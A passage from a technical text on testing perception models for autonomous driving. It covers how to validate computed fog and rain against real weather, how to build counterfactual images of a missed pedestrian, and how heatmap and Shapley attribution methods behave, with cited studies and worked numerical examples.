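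Generative image editors can produce more convincing weather than conventional tools, but they may also change the rest of the scene. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, edited 40 clear images to show fog, rain, snow or night. Three AI models that can interpret images then judged whether the new conditions looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. They accepted 95% of the results from the best generative editor, Qwen, but only 26% from the best conventional tool.

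Almost all of the conventional tool's rejections were for weather that looked artificial. For Qwen, two thirds of the rejections concerned only changes to the scene. These made up about 3.5% of all judgements, compared with about 10% for OpenAI's editor. If an editor removes a pedestrian or paints over her, the detector's failure to find her has nothing to do with the weather. Even a few such changes matter when the measured effect of fog is only 7 percentage points. Ruck and colleagues did not test a detector, so their results cannot show whether the accepted images cause the same errors as real weather.

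### Water drops on a racing car's camera

In *Worsening Perception*, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to match injected weather to real weather by detector performance instead of appearance. They used an autonomous racing car that follows a track marked by cones, which it finds with a small YOLO detector trained on real images. They sprayed water on the lens and drove laps, and five people sorted the recordings by how badly the drops impaired the view.

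| Images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Real, no drops | 0.793 |
| Real, very light drops | 0.796 |
| Real, light drops | 0.763 |
| Real, moderate drops | 0.730 |
| Real, heavy drops | 0.587 |
| Simulator, no drops | 0.715 |

The researchers also imitated drops by drawing semi-transparent circles on clean images from the real camera and from a simulated copy of the track. As they made the circles stronger, precision fell at about the same rate on both sets of images. It was roughly 8 percentage points lower on the simulated images throughout, even without any circles. Fursa and colleagues attribute this gap to the simulator's simple graphics and to training the detector only on real images.

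Both of these curves come from drawn drops. The researchers chose the strength of the circles so that the detector's precision matched its precision on a particular group of recordings with real drops. The agreement at that strength therefore does not validate the method, because the strength was chosen to produce it. To validate the method, they could have kept the strength fixed and checked whether it predicted the detector's precision on a new track with a wet lens.

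Fursa and colleagues wanted to test the software that uses the detections, so they needed only the errors to be realistic. But equal precision does not guarantee similar errors. A real drop can stay on the lens and hide the same part of the view for several seconds. If the injection software draws the circles in new places in every frame, each cone disappears only briefly, and the car can more easily make up for that.

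The researchers also darkened images to imitate dusk. In very low light, the edges of simulated objects stayed sharper than those in real images. The researchers suggest that the simulation may also need to model blur and the camera's automatic adjustment of its sensitivity.

### A pedestrian dummy in rain and fog

Indoor test halls can produce real water droplets under controlled conditions. In *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) recorded a pedestrian dummy with radar and lidar at eight distances from 3 to 44 m, for five seconds at a time. They tested clear air, rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour, and fog with 20 and 6 m visibility. They counted the dummy as detected if it returned an average of at least ten lidar points or one radar point, so the results apply to the sensors and not to a neural network.

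Even this fog was uneven. Visibility in the 20 m setting varied between 17 and 23 m, so the share of visible light that gets through from an object 20 m away varied between about 3% and 7%. A rendering with constant fog has no such fluctuations.

Weihmayr and colleagues used the measurements to correct formulas for how rain and fog weaken a signal. They multiplied each predicted loss by a coefficient meant to account for effects the formulas omit, such as drops on the sensor and changes in how well the pedestrian reflects the signal. A coefficient of 1 means no correction. The radar needed only an adjustment that did not depend on the weather. For the lidar, the coefficient was slightly above 1 in rain but only 0.199 in fog.

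The fog coefficient is surprising, because drops on the sensor should increase the loss rather than reduce it to a fifth. The units may explain this. The published formula multiplies the signal from an object d metres away by 10<sup>−γd/1000</sup>, where γ is the loss rate. If γ is in decibels per kilometre, as is usual for such formulas, the correct factor for a pulse that travels there and back is 10<sup>−γd/5000</sup>, which is what the published formula gives when γ is multiplied by the coefficient of 0.2.

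On this reading, the lidar lost about as much signal in fog as the textbook formula predicts. In rain, it lost more than five times the predicted amount. Drops on the sensor might help explain the excess. A fitted coefficient can thus compensate for a mistake in a formula as easily as for a missing physical effect, so engineers should check that its value makes physical sense.

The corrected model matched the measurements better than the original formulas did, but Weihmayr and colleagues had fitted it to those same measurements. They also took no measurements between a visibility of 20 m and clear air, where most fog on roads lies.

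### Real and simulated weather on the same road

Aldoski, Koren and Miletics (2026) make the closest comparison for cameras in *Impact of Environmental Conditions on YOLOv8-Based Traffic Sign Detection*. They used recordings of the same stretch of road in sunshine and in rain, with the same camera settings and the same 55 traffic signs. They also simulated rain on the sunny video by adding blur and obstructions and changing the contrast, colour and brightness.

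The detector's average confidence was 0.825 in sunshine, 0.408 in real rain and 0.395 in simulated rain. Confidence did not differ significantly between real and simulated rain (p = 0.770), although the sharpness and colour saturation of the detected signs differed substantially. The result supports using this simulation to estimate the detector's average confidence in one rainfall on one road. It does not show that real and simulated rain affected the same signs, because signs that are easier to detect in simulated rain can offset signs that are harder to detect in it. The researchers also simulated snow, but had no real snow for comparison.

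Unlike traffic signs, pedestrians and cars move between recordings, and Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, consider it practically impossible to record real scenes that differ only in the weather. They used ACDC, a collection of real images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with clear images for comparison. A detector trained on all of these conditions had an average precision of 53.0 in fog but 32.3 in clear weather. The foggy images contained fewer and larger objects, so fog seemed to help detection, much as snowfall did in the lidar recordings of Yang and Bos.

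An engineer who added fog to the clear ACDC images and compared the result with the real foggy ones would conclude that her fog was far too harsh, even if it reproduced real fog perfectly. For a fair test, she has to compare objects of similar size and visibility, or objects that do not move.

### Equal scores with different misses

Average precision can hide differences between a detector's results in real and injected weather, even when the objects are the same. In a hypothetical example, an engineer records the same 1,000 pedestrians in clear air and in real fog, then adds computed fog to the clear-air recordings.

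| | Missed in real fog | Found in real fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in computed fog | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Found in computed fog | 100 | 770 | 870 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The detector misses 13% of the 1,000 pedestrians in both real and injected fog, and if the false alarms and scores are also similar, average precision will be nearly the same. But of the 130 pedestrians it missed in real fog, it missed only 30 in injected fog. The results agree for 800 pedestrians, compared with about 774 if the two sets of misses were unrelated.

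The 100 pedestrians missed only in computed fog might be far away, while the 100 missed only in real fog might be close to the car but hidden by a water drop on the lens. Missing the second group is more dangerous, but average precision gives both groups the same weight. Fewer false alarms can also offset a rise in misses, so that the score doesn't show it.

*Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) compares detection results object by object, using photographs of rocks in artificial lunar terrain and two sets of rendered copies. For each rock, it measures how well the detector's best box overlaps the labelled one, then takes the absolute difference in overlap between the photograph and the rendering so that gains and losses don't cancel. With a detector trained on the photographs, the average difference was 0.23 for one rendering method and 0.32 for the other. The first method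 is better, but 0.23 is still large on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a second photograph of each rock, we can't tell how much of that difference is ordinary variation.

### A validation procedure

To validate her computed fog, the engineer should first tie its strength to a measured quantity, such as visibility. She can get real fog of known density in a chamber such as CEREMA's 30-metre chamber in France. Its instruments measure visibility between 5 and 1,000 m once per second, as well as droplet size, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020). Road recordings are less suitable because many have weather labels but no measured visibility or rainfall, as *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* points out.

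*Challenges of YOLO Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain* (2023) uses a formula, based on comparisons with real images, to convert a rainfall rate into a number of rendered drops. *CrowdCC* (2026) adjusts synthetic rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real photographs. The paper cautions that this does not show whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

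Next, the engineer records dummies and parked cars in clear air and twice in real fog, then adds computed fog of the measured density to the clear recording. She compares misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes separately, and breaks the misses down by distance and clothing. The two recordings in real fog show how much results vary between them, and she can't expect results from computed fog to match those from real fog more closely than that.

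She should also decide in advance how large a difference she will accept, because a small test may fail to detect a large difference. Suppose she accepts 2 percentage points. In the invented example, the miss rates are equal, but the 95% confidence interval for their difference runs from −2.8 to 2.8 points, so 1,000 pedestrians are too few to rule out a difference of more than 2 points. She would need about 1,900 independent pedestrians. Public test sets can be far smaller. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 101 real images in Foggy Driving.

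Before using computed fog to choose between detectors, an engineer must check that it ranks them in the same order as real fog does. With three detectors, the rankings would match by chance one time in six, but with five only one time in 120. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison for segmentation networks in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using ACDC and a standard set of 15 synthetic corruptions.

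| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation between the networks' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the synthetic set as a whole is a reliable proxy for comparing networks, but this need not hold for a single condition. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A high correlation may therefore reflect the general quality of the networks more than the realism of the weather. It also doesn't measure the size of the losses, since it could be perfect even if every network lost twice as much in real snow as in synthetic snow.

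Finally, the engineer has to state where her comparison applies. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) proposes comparing performance only on real and synthetic objects in similar contexts, and reporting what share of each set has a counterpart in the other. If few of the real objects have a synthetic counterpart, the synthetic images do not cover the variety of real scenes.

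A test in a 30-metre chamber might support her computed fog for visibilities from 50 to 200 m, in daylight, with a dry lens and pedestrians up to 30 m away. The woman on the November road was 40 m away at dusk, so the test would not cover that case.

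## Counterfactual images of single failures

Injection experiments measure average effects, so they do not give the engineer a fog-free image of the woman on the November road. To get one, the engineer can rebuild the scene in a simulator and rerun it without fog, or use a generative model to edit the fog out of the photograph.

### Rerunning a simulated scene

A simulator lets the engineer change one setting and leave the others alone, but if simulated drivers slow down in fog, the camera will be somewhere else when the woman steps off the kerb. The engineer can prevent this by recording all positions in the foggy run and replaying them in the clear one. To check the simulator, she first repeats the foggy run unchanged, which should give identical images. She then compares the logs of the foggy and clear runs, where every pedestrian should have the same position, posture and visible share.

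It is harder to show that the simulated scene resembles the real one. At a minimum, the detector should also miss the simulated woman in fog, with a score near the original 0.34. Even then, it may miss her for a different reason, such as simple graphics, which lowered precision on the simulated racetrack of Fursa and colleagues.

A rerun can also mislead if the network reacts erratically to any change. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe such a case in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. They trained a network to play the Atari game Amidar and wanted to test explanations of its moves, such as that it turned west to avoid an enemy. To do so, they removed enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited.

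The network's score fell sharply every time, even with no enemies on the board. Druce and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so the enemy did not explain the turn west. Similarly, if the woman's score jumps whenever the engineer changes anything in the simulated street, a jump after removing the fog is weak evidence that the fog had lowered it.

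### Editing the photograph

An edited photograph keeps the real street and the real camera, but the editor has to recover what the fog hid. In principle, the engineer can do this by rearranging the formula for adding fog:

scene = (image − airlight × (1 − t)) / t

For a pedestrian 40 m away, t is 0.73 in moderate fog (β = 0.008) and 0.04 in dense fog (β = 0.08). In dense fog, a brightness difference of 50 between coat and road shrinks to 2. The camera rounds brightness to whole numbers, and dividing by t turns a rounding error of half a step into an error of 12 steps. Sensor noise also grows about 25 times. In moderate fog, errors grow only 1.4 times, so the calculation may work if the distances are right.

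A generative editor avoids the grainy result by filling in what such scenes usually look like. In dense fog, it has to invent much of the woman. The invented woman may look more like a typical pedestrian than the real one did, and the detector may find her for that reason.

The editor may also change the light. If most of the clear street scenes it learned from were sunny, it may brighten the sky when instructed to remove the fog, and the engineer would then attribute an effect of dusk to fog. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, acknowledge that editing models are subject to the general limits on inferring interventions from observations, but point out that users can at least look at the edited image and check whether the right property changed. The engineer can compare the sky, the street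 lamps, the van and the woman's outline in the edited image with those in the original.

### The smallest change that flips the output

With a simulated rerun or an edited photograph, the engineer changes a chosen factor and checks whether the output changes. In much of the literature on explainable AI, "counterfactual" refers to a different procedure, which starts from a desired output and searches for the smallest change to the input that produces it. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank's software that rejects a loan application. The search might find that the software would have accepted the applicant if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan.

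The search looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y)

Here x is the original input, f is the network and y is the desired output. The first term measures how far the altered input is from the original, and the second measures how far the network's output for the altered input is from y. The number λ sets the balance between them. For the woman, y could be any score of at least 0.5.

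Attackers solve the same problem to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong. Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by whether the new output is wrong and by how close the altered input must be to the original. An altered image in which the detector finds the woman is not an adversarial example in this sense, because she is there. But the search can still produce that image by making the same kind of imperceptible change.

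Suppose the woman's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, so it contains 12,000 colour values. If changing each value by one step out of 255 in the right direction raises the score by 0.00002, changing all of them raises it by 0.24, from 0.34 to 0.58, and nobody would notice the difference in the image. Clearing the fog might change each value by 30 steps. If d is the sum of the squared changes, the cleared image is then 900 times as far from the original as the image with the invisible pattern, so the search will return the pattern. This result shows that the score is fragile, but not how the weather affected it.

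Researchers disagree about why networks are so sensitive to such patterns. One explanation Freiesleben reviews is that many networks add up their inputs in a nearly linear way. Another is that the patterns are useful regularities in the training data that people do not use. Even if the second explanation is right, the pattern in the woman's image would not be fog.

### Brighter clothing and brighter pixels

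Druce and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with the example of a pedestrian whom a detector missed. An engineer might want to know whether the detector would have found him in brighter clothing. That question is about the world, but the network's input consists of pixels. Druce and colleagues warn that drawing conclusions about clothing from changes to pixels has produced misleading answers.

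A brighter coat would reflect more light onto the road, and its folds and shadows would look different. Adding 50 to every pixel value of a dark coat reproduces neither effect. If the detector then finds the pedestrian, it may have responded to a combination of pixels that no real coat would produce.

The same mismatch affects what counts as a small change. The search-based approach borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked what happens in the possible world closest to ours in which the condition holds. Freiesleben notes that Lewis considered the vague notion of closeness the weak spot of his theory. Removing the fog from the November evening would change few facts about the scene but almost every pixel in the image. Adding the invisible pattern keeps the image much closer to the original in pixel values, but the pattern corresponds to nothing that could have happened on the road.

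Druce and colleagues therefore learned a separate causal model of the network's behaviour, using variables that people can understand, which for a pedestrian detector might be height, clothing colour and position. Such a model still allows many explanations, since one large change or several small ones may be enough to change the network's output. They compare this to flowers that died because neither the gardener nor the Queen of England watered them. Either could have saved the flowers, but people normally name only the gardener. Similarly, an airport floodlight beside the road might have allowed the network to detect the woman, but software has no established way to rank the missing floodlight below the fog as a cause.

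### Searching among realistic images

One way to avoid invisible patterns is to restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) compared searches with and without this restriction on images with known problems. One set contained simulated views of the moon, and the other contained photographs of German speed limit signs. Each set had 600 images on which a classifier's competency was low. Competency is a score that combines the classifier's confidence with how familiar the image is. Each set included 100 images for each of six causes of low competency: an unfamiliar object or sign, wrong brightness, wrong contrast, wrong saturation, noise, and pixelation.

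They used five methods to look for similar images with high competency. One changed the pixels directly. Others used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. The table shows how often three of the methods succeeded and how much they visibly changed the image, on a scale where 0 means no perceptible change.

| Method | Moon: success | Moon: visible change | Signs: success | Signs: visible change |
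|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over pixels | 80.0% | 0.02 | 98.3% | 0.01 |
| Compress and rebuild, without a search | 88.7% | 0.59 | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| Search over the compressed code | 98.3% | 0.59 | 100.0% | 0.47 |

The pixel search usually succeeded by making barely visible changes, which generally left the real problem in place. Searching over the code often corrected the problem, for example by darkening an overexposed image. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that a method finds the cause.

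Compressing and rebuilding the image was enough alone in most cases. Passing the foggy photograph through an editor may likewise change the detector's result, even if the editor removes no fog. The effect is probably exaggerated here, because the competency score depends on how well the same autoencoder rebuilds an image.

Pohland and Tomlin then asked a language model that can interpret images to name the cause. When it saw only the original image, it was right about 19% of the time, little better than the 17% it would have scored by always answering "pixelation". When it also saw a counterfactual from one of the autoencoder methods, it was right 29% to 37% of the time. Most of the improvement came from images where the cause was noise. Where the cause was a change in contrast, which fog reduces, accuracy with a counterfactual was between 1% and 13%. After extra training on examples, the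 model reached at least 98% without counterfactuals, and adding them did not help.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to guide the search with causal assumptions. Its method, CECAS, uses an adversarial attack to flip the output. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then filters out meaningless patterns. CECAS also penalises changes to "spurious" factors, which accompany the correct label but do not determine it. For instance, it avoids a fault of an earlier method, which made some women in portraits look older by adding dark patches to their chins, because beards and age go together in men.

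Qiao and colleagues compared CECAS with ACE, a leading earlier method, on street scenes. Both flipped the classifier's output in 99.9% of cases. CECAS made smaller visible changes (0.015 compared with 0.032), but its images were less realistic by a standard measure (13.9 compared with 9.5, where lower is better).

The penalty causes a problem for anyone investigating fog. Fog does not determine whether a pedestrian is present, so it is a spurious factor for this label, and the method would try to leave it unchanged even though the detector may depend on it. Qiao and colleagues concede that a network may use spurious factors, but consider changes to them less informative. However, the patches on the chins may have been informative if the classifier treated beards as a sign of age.

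### Testing the proposed explanation

A search produces a pair of images, and someone still has to work out which of the differences mattered. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, use counterfactual images to suggest explanations and then test them by changing the named factor. Their method has four steps:

1. A search produces counterfactuals for many images.
2. A language model that can interpret images describes what changed in each pair.
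3. Another language model looks for patterns in the descriptions and proposes general explanations, such as "the classifier responds to red objects".
4. An editing model adds the proposed factor to images without it and removes it from images that have it. The average change in the classifier's output is the estimated causal effect.

Before the last step, the method discards factors that have little statistical association with the output. The table gives some results for a classifier that labels faces as old or young.

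| Factor | Association with "old" | Estimated causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 2.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 26.4% | 6.5% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 11.5% |

Glasses have the largest effect of the four factors, but an engineer who ranked the factors by association would have put them last. Adding glasses and a receding hairline together had an effect of 24.6%, much more than the sum of their separate effects. For the woman, the engineer should also remove the fog and lighten the coat in the same image, since a miss may depend on both.

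The effects may be small partly because the edits were weak. Zablocki and colleagues also tested GIFT on 12 classifiers they had trained to recognise particular objects in simple synthetic scenes, such as purple objects or yellow rubber ones. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them, but the estimated effects of these rules were only 24% to 72%. If a classifier has learned its rule, actually adding or removing the object should change its output in almost every image. Much of the shortfall probably comes from failed edits, such as those that removed one metal object but left another.

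In a test with street scenes, the classifier judged whether a car could turn right. Its developers had deliberately trained it to answer "no" whenever vehicles were in the left lane. GIFT found this bias, with an estimated effect of 45%, but ranked it below "dense traffic", a harmless explanation, at 51%. Adding dense traffic probably also puts vehicles in the left lane, so the 51% would include the effect of the bias. Adding vehicles only on the right would separate the two effects.

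All these effects are averages over many images, and they rely on the editor leaving everything else nearly undisturbed, as Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge.

### Changing a property by degrees

Penzel and Denzler stay with a single image and change one property gradually. Their editor is a diffusion model that follows written instructions. At each step, it predicts the noise in the image once with the instruction and once without, and combines the predictions:

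noise = without + s × (with − without)

Raising s makes the image follow the instruction more closely. They edited an image many times with increasing s, ran the classifier on every version and averaged the size of the change in its output from one version to the next.

To test the method, the researchers trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One learned from animals of all colours, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. The second network correctly classified 94% of new images with the same colours but only 46% with the colours reversed, so it had evidently learned to rely on fur colour. The researchers then darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog. The last column of the table comes from the supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, the 2026 version of the paper.

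| Training images | Average change, one dog | Did the output flip? | Average change, many light dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0099 | No | 0.0009 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.0034 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.0030 |

Across many dogs, the biased networks clearly react more strongly. For the single dog, the unbiased network's value is almost as high as theirs, although it classified the image as "dog" throughout. The supplement's settings imply about 90 steps, so a value of 0.0110 adds up to a change of about 1, the most a probability can change in one direction. The unbiased network's changes add up to 0.9, but its probability for "cat" never passed 0.5, so it must have gone both up and down. Because the measure counts movement in both directions, an engineer should look at the whole curve before calling a factor decisive.

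Penzel and Denzler also shuffled the order of the outputs 10,000 times to check whether the changes were systematic. Darkening the background passed this test for all three networks, although its largest value was 0.0006 and it never flipped an output. A significant result therefore doesn't mean that the factor matters much. It also doesn't rule out an editing flaw that grows steadily with s.

The strength s has no physical unit, unlike the extinction coefficient of computed fog. The supplement shows that the value of s at which the output flips depends mainly on a separate setting, which controls how closely the edited image must resemble the original. If the detector finds the woman again at s = 8, the engineer cannot convert this into metres of visibility.

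Another experiment shows that an answer about one image may change with further training. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to distinguish young faces from old ones and, after each pass through the training data, tested the effect of greying the hair in an image of one young person. For one type of network, the effect rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the network classified the unedited face correctly every time. If the company has updated its detector since November, the engineer must therefore use the version that was in the car.

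### How people interpret counterfactuals

Counterfactual images can help people notice a problem they would otherwise miss. Zemni and colleagues, who developed the search method OCTET, asked people to find the left-lane bias in the street-scene classifier. Zablocki and colleagues report that 65% found it with counterfactual images, while nobody who saw only ordinary images and the classifier's answers did. In a group of 20, 65% is 13 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 85%. The difference from zero is convincing even in groups this small, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

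The study tested a strong, deliberately introduced bias. Such a test does not show how often people see a bias in counterfactual images when there is none. An engineer who already suspects fog would be especially prone to this mistake.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, show that people can also read too much into a correct explanation. Their two experiments had 364 participants in total. In the first, 93 people advised Tom, a fictional friend who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including his education, his office plant and whether he rented a penthouse.

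One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. All participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each change as a way to earn more.

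The explanations made people more likely to think that the factors cause higher salaries. This was unjustified, because a system can use the fact that someone rents a penthouse to predict their salary even though renting a penthouse does not raise anyone's pay. In the second experiment, reminding people that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect.

The participants were laypeople, and engineers may be more careful. The situation also differs for a detector, because its output is the event under investigation. If editing the image changes the output, the edit caused the change, but this doesn't show that clearer weather would have had the same effect on the road. An incident report should therefore describe the edit and state that the detector found the woman in the edited image before making any claim about the fog.

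### Checks for the fog edit

Before relying on an edited image of the woman, the engineer can run some controls. She first passes the photograph through the editor with an instruction to leave it as it is, which measures the effect of the editor itself. Next, she changes something irrelevant, such as the colour of a house far from the woman. Removing fog alters far more pixels than repainting a house, so she should also try a slight tint over the whole image.

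Generative image editors start from random noise and give a different result each time, so the analyst makes 20 versions of every edit. She also brightens the dusk while keeping the fog, because dusk is the main alternative explanation for the failure.

Before running the detector, two colleagues outline the visible parts of the woman in the original and in every edited version. They discard versions in which her outline, position or posture has changed, or in which the editor has drawn the legs that the van hides. They also discard fog-free versions with a brighter sky. If they judged the images after seeing the detector's results, they might be too lenient with those that confirm their suspicion.

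Suppose the results are as follows.

| Edit | Versions that pass | Woman found | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 1 | 0.36 |
| House repainted | 20 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Whole image tinted | 20 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Dusk brightened, fog kept | 18 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Fog removed, dusk kept | 15 | 11 | 0.57 |

Removing the fog usually restores the detection, and the controls rarely do. This supports fog more than dusk as a cause of the miss. However, 11 detections out of 15 can't be read as a 73% probability that the detector would have found the pedestrian on a clear evening, because all the versions come from the same editor. If it tends to draw pedestrians too clearly, it will do so in most of them, and making more versions will not correct this.

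She can look for such a tendency by photographing a dummy in a fog chamber, with and without fog, at the same distance and in the same dim light. She then has the editor remove the fog from the foggy photograph and compares the detector's score on the edited image with its score on the real clear one. If the edited images score 0.15 higher on average, a similar error could account for most of the woman's rise from 0.36 to 0.57.

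In very dense fog, the engineer's colleagues may be unable to outline the woman in the original photograph. They then cannot check whether she has the same shape in the edited image, so the engineer should leave open whether the detector would have found her without the fog.

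## Tests of heatmaps and feature attributions

When the fog is too dense for a trustworthy edit, the engineer can still use feature attribution, which needs little more than the original photograph and the network. It gives each pixel or other input feature a share of the network's output, and engineers often draw these shares over the image as a heatmap. If the heatmap for the woman on the November road were brightest along the edge of the van, whether the engineer could blame the van would depend on how the method calculates the shares.

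### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017, uses the feature maps from one of the network's last layers. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the image a certain pattern occurs.

1. The analyst picks an output, such as the score for "pedestrian".
2. For every value in every map, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if that value rose slightly.
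3. It averages the gradients within each map. This average is the map's weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero.

For position p and feature maps A<sub>k</sub> with weights w<sub>k</sub>, the result is

heat(p) = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> A<sub>k</sub>(p))

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 1, the heat is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where their values are 1 and 6, the total is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so the heatmap shows zero.

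Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network, but it highlights regions coarsely, as Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP, which Yang and Bos used in their snow study, is a family of methods for estimating them. A feature's share is the average change in the output when one adds it to a subset of the other features:

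φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all subsets that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. With two features, each feature has two such subsets, each with a weight of one half.

Suppose the engineer had four versions of the woman's image, with these scores:

| | Light coat | Dark coat |
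|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Fog | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Adding fog lowers the score by 0.10 if the coat is light and by 0.21 if it is dark, so fog's share is the average, −0.155. Adding the dark coat lowers it by 0.15 without fog and by 0.26 with fog, so the coat's share is −0.205. The shares add up to −0.36, which equals 0.34 − 0.70.

The table gives a score of 0.55 for a dark coat without fog, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector would have found the woman if there had been no fog. An engineer who estimated that score by adding fog's Shapley value of 0.155 to the actual score of 0.34 would get 0.495 and wrongly conclude that the detector would have missed the woman anyway. The estimate is too low because the Shapley value averages fog's effect with a dark coat and its effect with a light coat, which the woman was not wearing.

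In practice, nobody has these four images, and the features are usually pixels or patches of the photograph. With 50 patches there are about 10<sup>15</sup> subsets, so the software estimates the shares from a sample of them. It "removes" a patch by replacing it with a baseline, such as plain grey or the same patch from other images.

The results of Integrated Gradients, a related method, depend on the choice of baseline image. The method gradually turns the baseline into the real image, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the real pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is black, as it often is, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero, and a very dark coat would seem almost irrelevant, however much the network depends on them.

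### Explaining a detection that did not happen

These methods explain an output, but a missed detection leaves no box to explain, so the engineer has to choose one of the discarded candidates. Besides the woman's box, which scored 0.34, there may be another around her head and shoulders that scored 0.31 and has a different heatmap. To avoid choosing a candidate for its heatmap, the engineer should fix a rule in advance, such as taking the highest-scoring candidate that overlaps the labelled box by at least 0.5. If the best candidate scores only 0.01, there is hardly any response to explain.

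Grad-CAM's last step sets negative totals to zero, so the heatmap shows what supported the score of 0.34 but omits what lowered it. The engineer can reverse the signs of the weights to map what lowered the score instead. Each weight is an average over the whole image, so a heatmap for the woman may also highlight other pedestrians.

Fog is especially hard to show in a heatmap because it affects every pixel, so no single region can be highlighted as the fog. Software also commonly rescales a heatmap so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. If fog halved all the values, the rescaled heatmap would look the same. Comparing the original values with those for a fog-free image of the same scene could reveal the change, but that image is missing.

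### Tests with a known answer

A heatmap can highlight a pedestrian convincingly even if the method only traces outlines. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects its reasoning should change completely. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that many gradient-based methods failed such tests. Grad-CAM passed, but passing is a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong region.

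In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted misleading signals in training images, so they knew what the networks relied on. The explanations they tested did not reliably reveal signals the user did not already suspect, especially hard-to-see ones such as a blurred background. Fog is more like this blur than like a conspicuous label in a corner. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to signals that the network did not use.

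When the correct heatmap is unknown, researchers often test a heatmap by deleting pixels in the order of importance it gives them and recording how quickly the model's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the result depends on the size of the deleted areas, what replaces them, and whether one tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one. For a missed pedestrian, this last choice means tracking the score for either "nothing there" or "pedestrian".

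Different tests also rank the methods differently, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). It cites a deliberately absurd attribution method, Fake-CAM, that outperformed leading methods on existing measures. For instance, a measure that keeps only the highlighted pixels and checks whether the score stays high would reward a map that highlights almost everything. A more basic problem, according to the survey, is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. The score may therefore drop because of the grey patches themselves rather than the loss of what they cover.

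### Recovering injected causes

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, tested heatmaps on the task of clustering failure images. Engineers with hundreds of failures can have software cluster the images, then look at a few from each cluster and name what they have in common. This works only if the failures in a cluster have the same cause.

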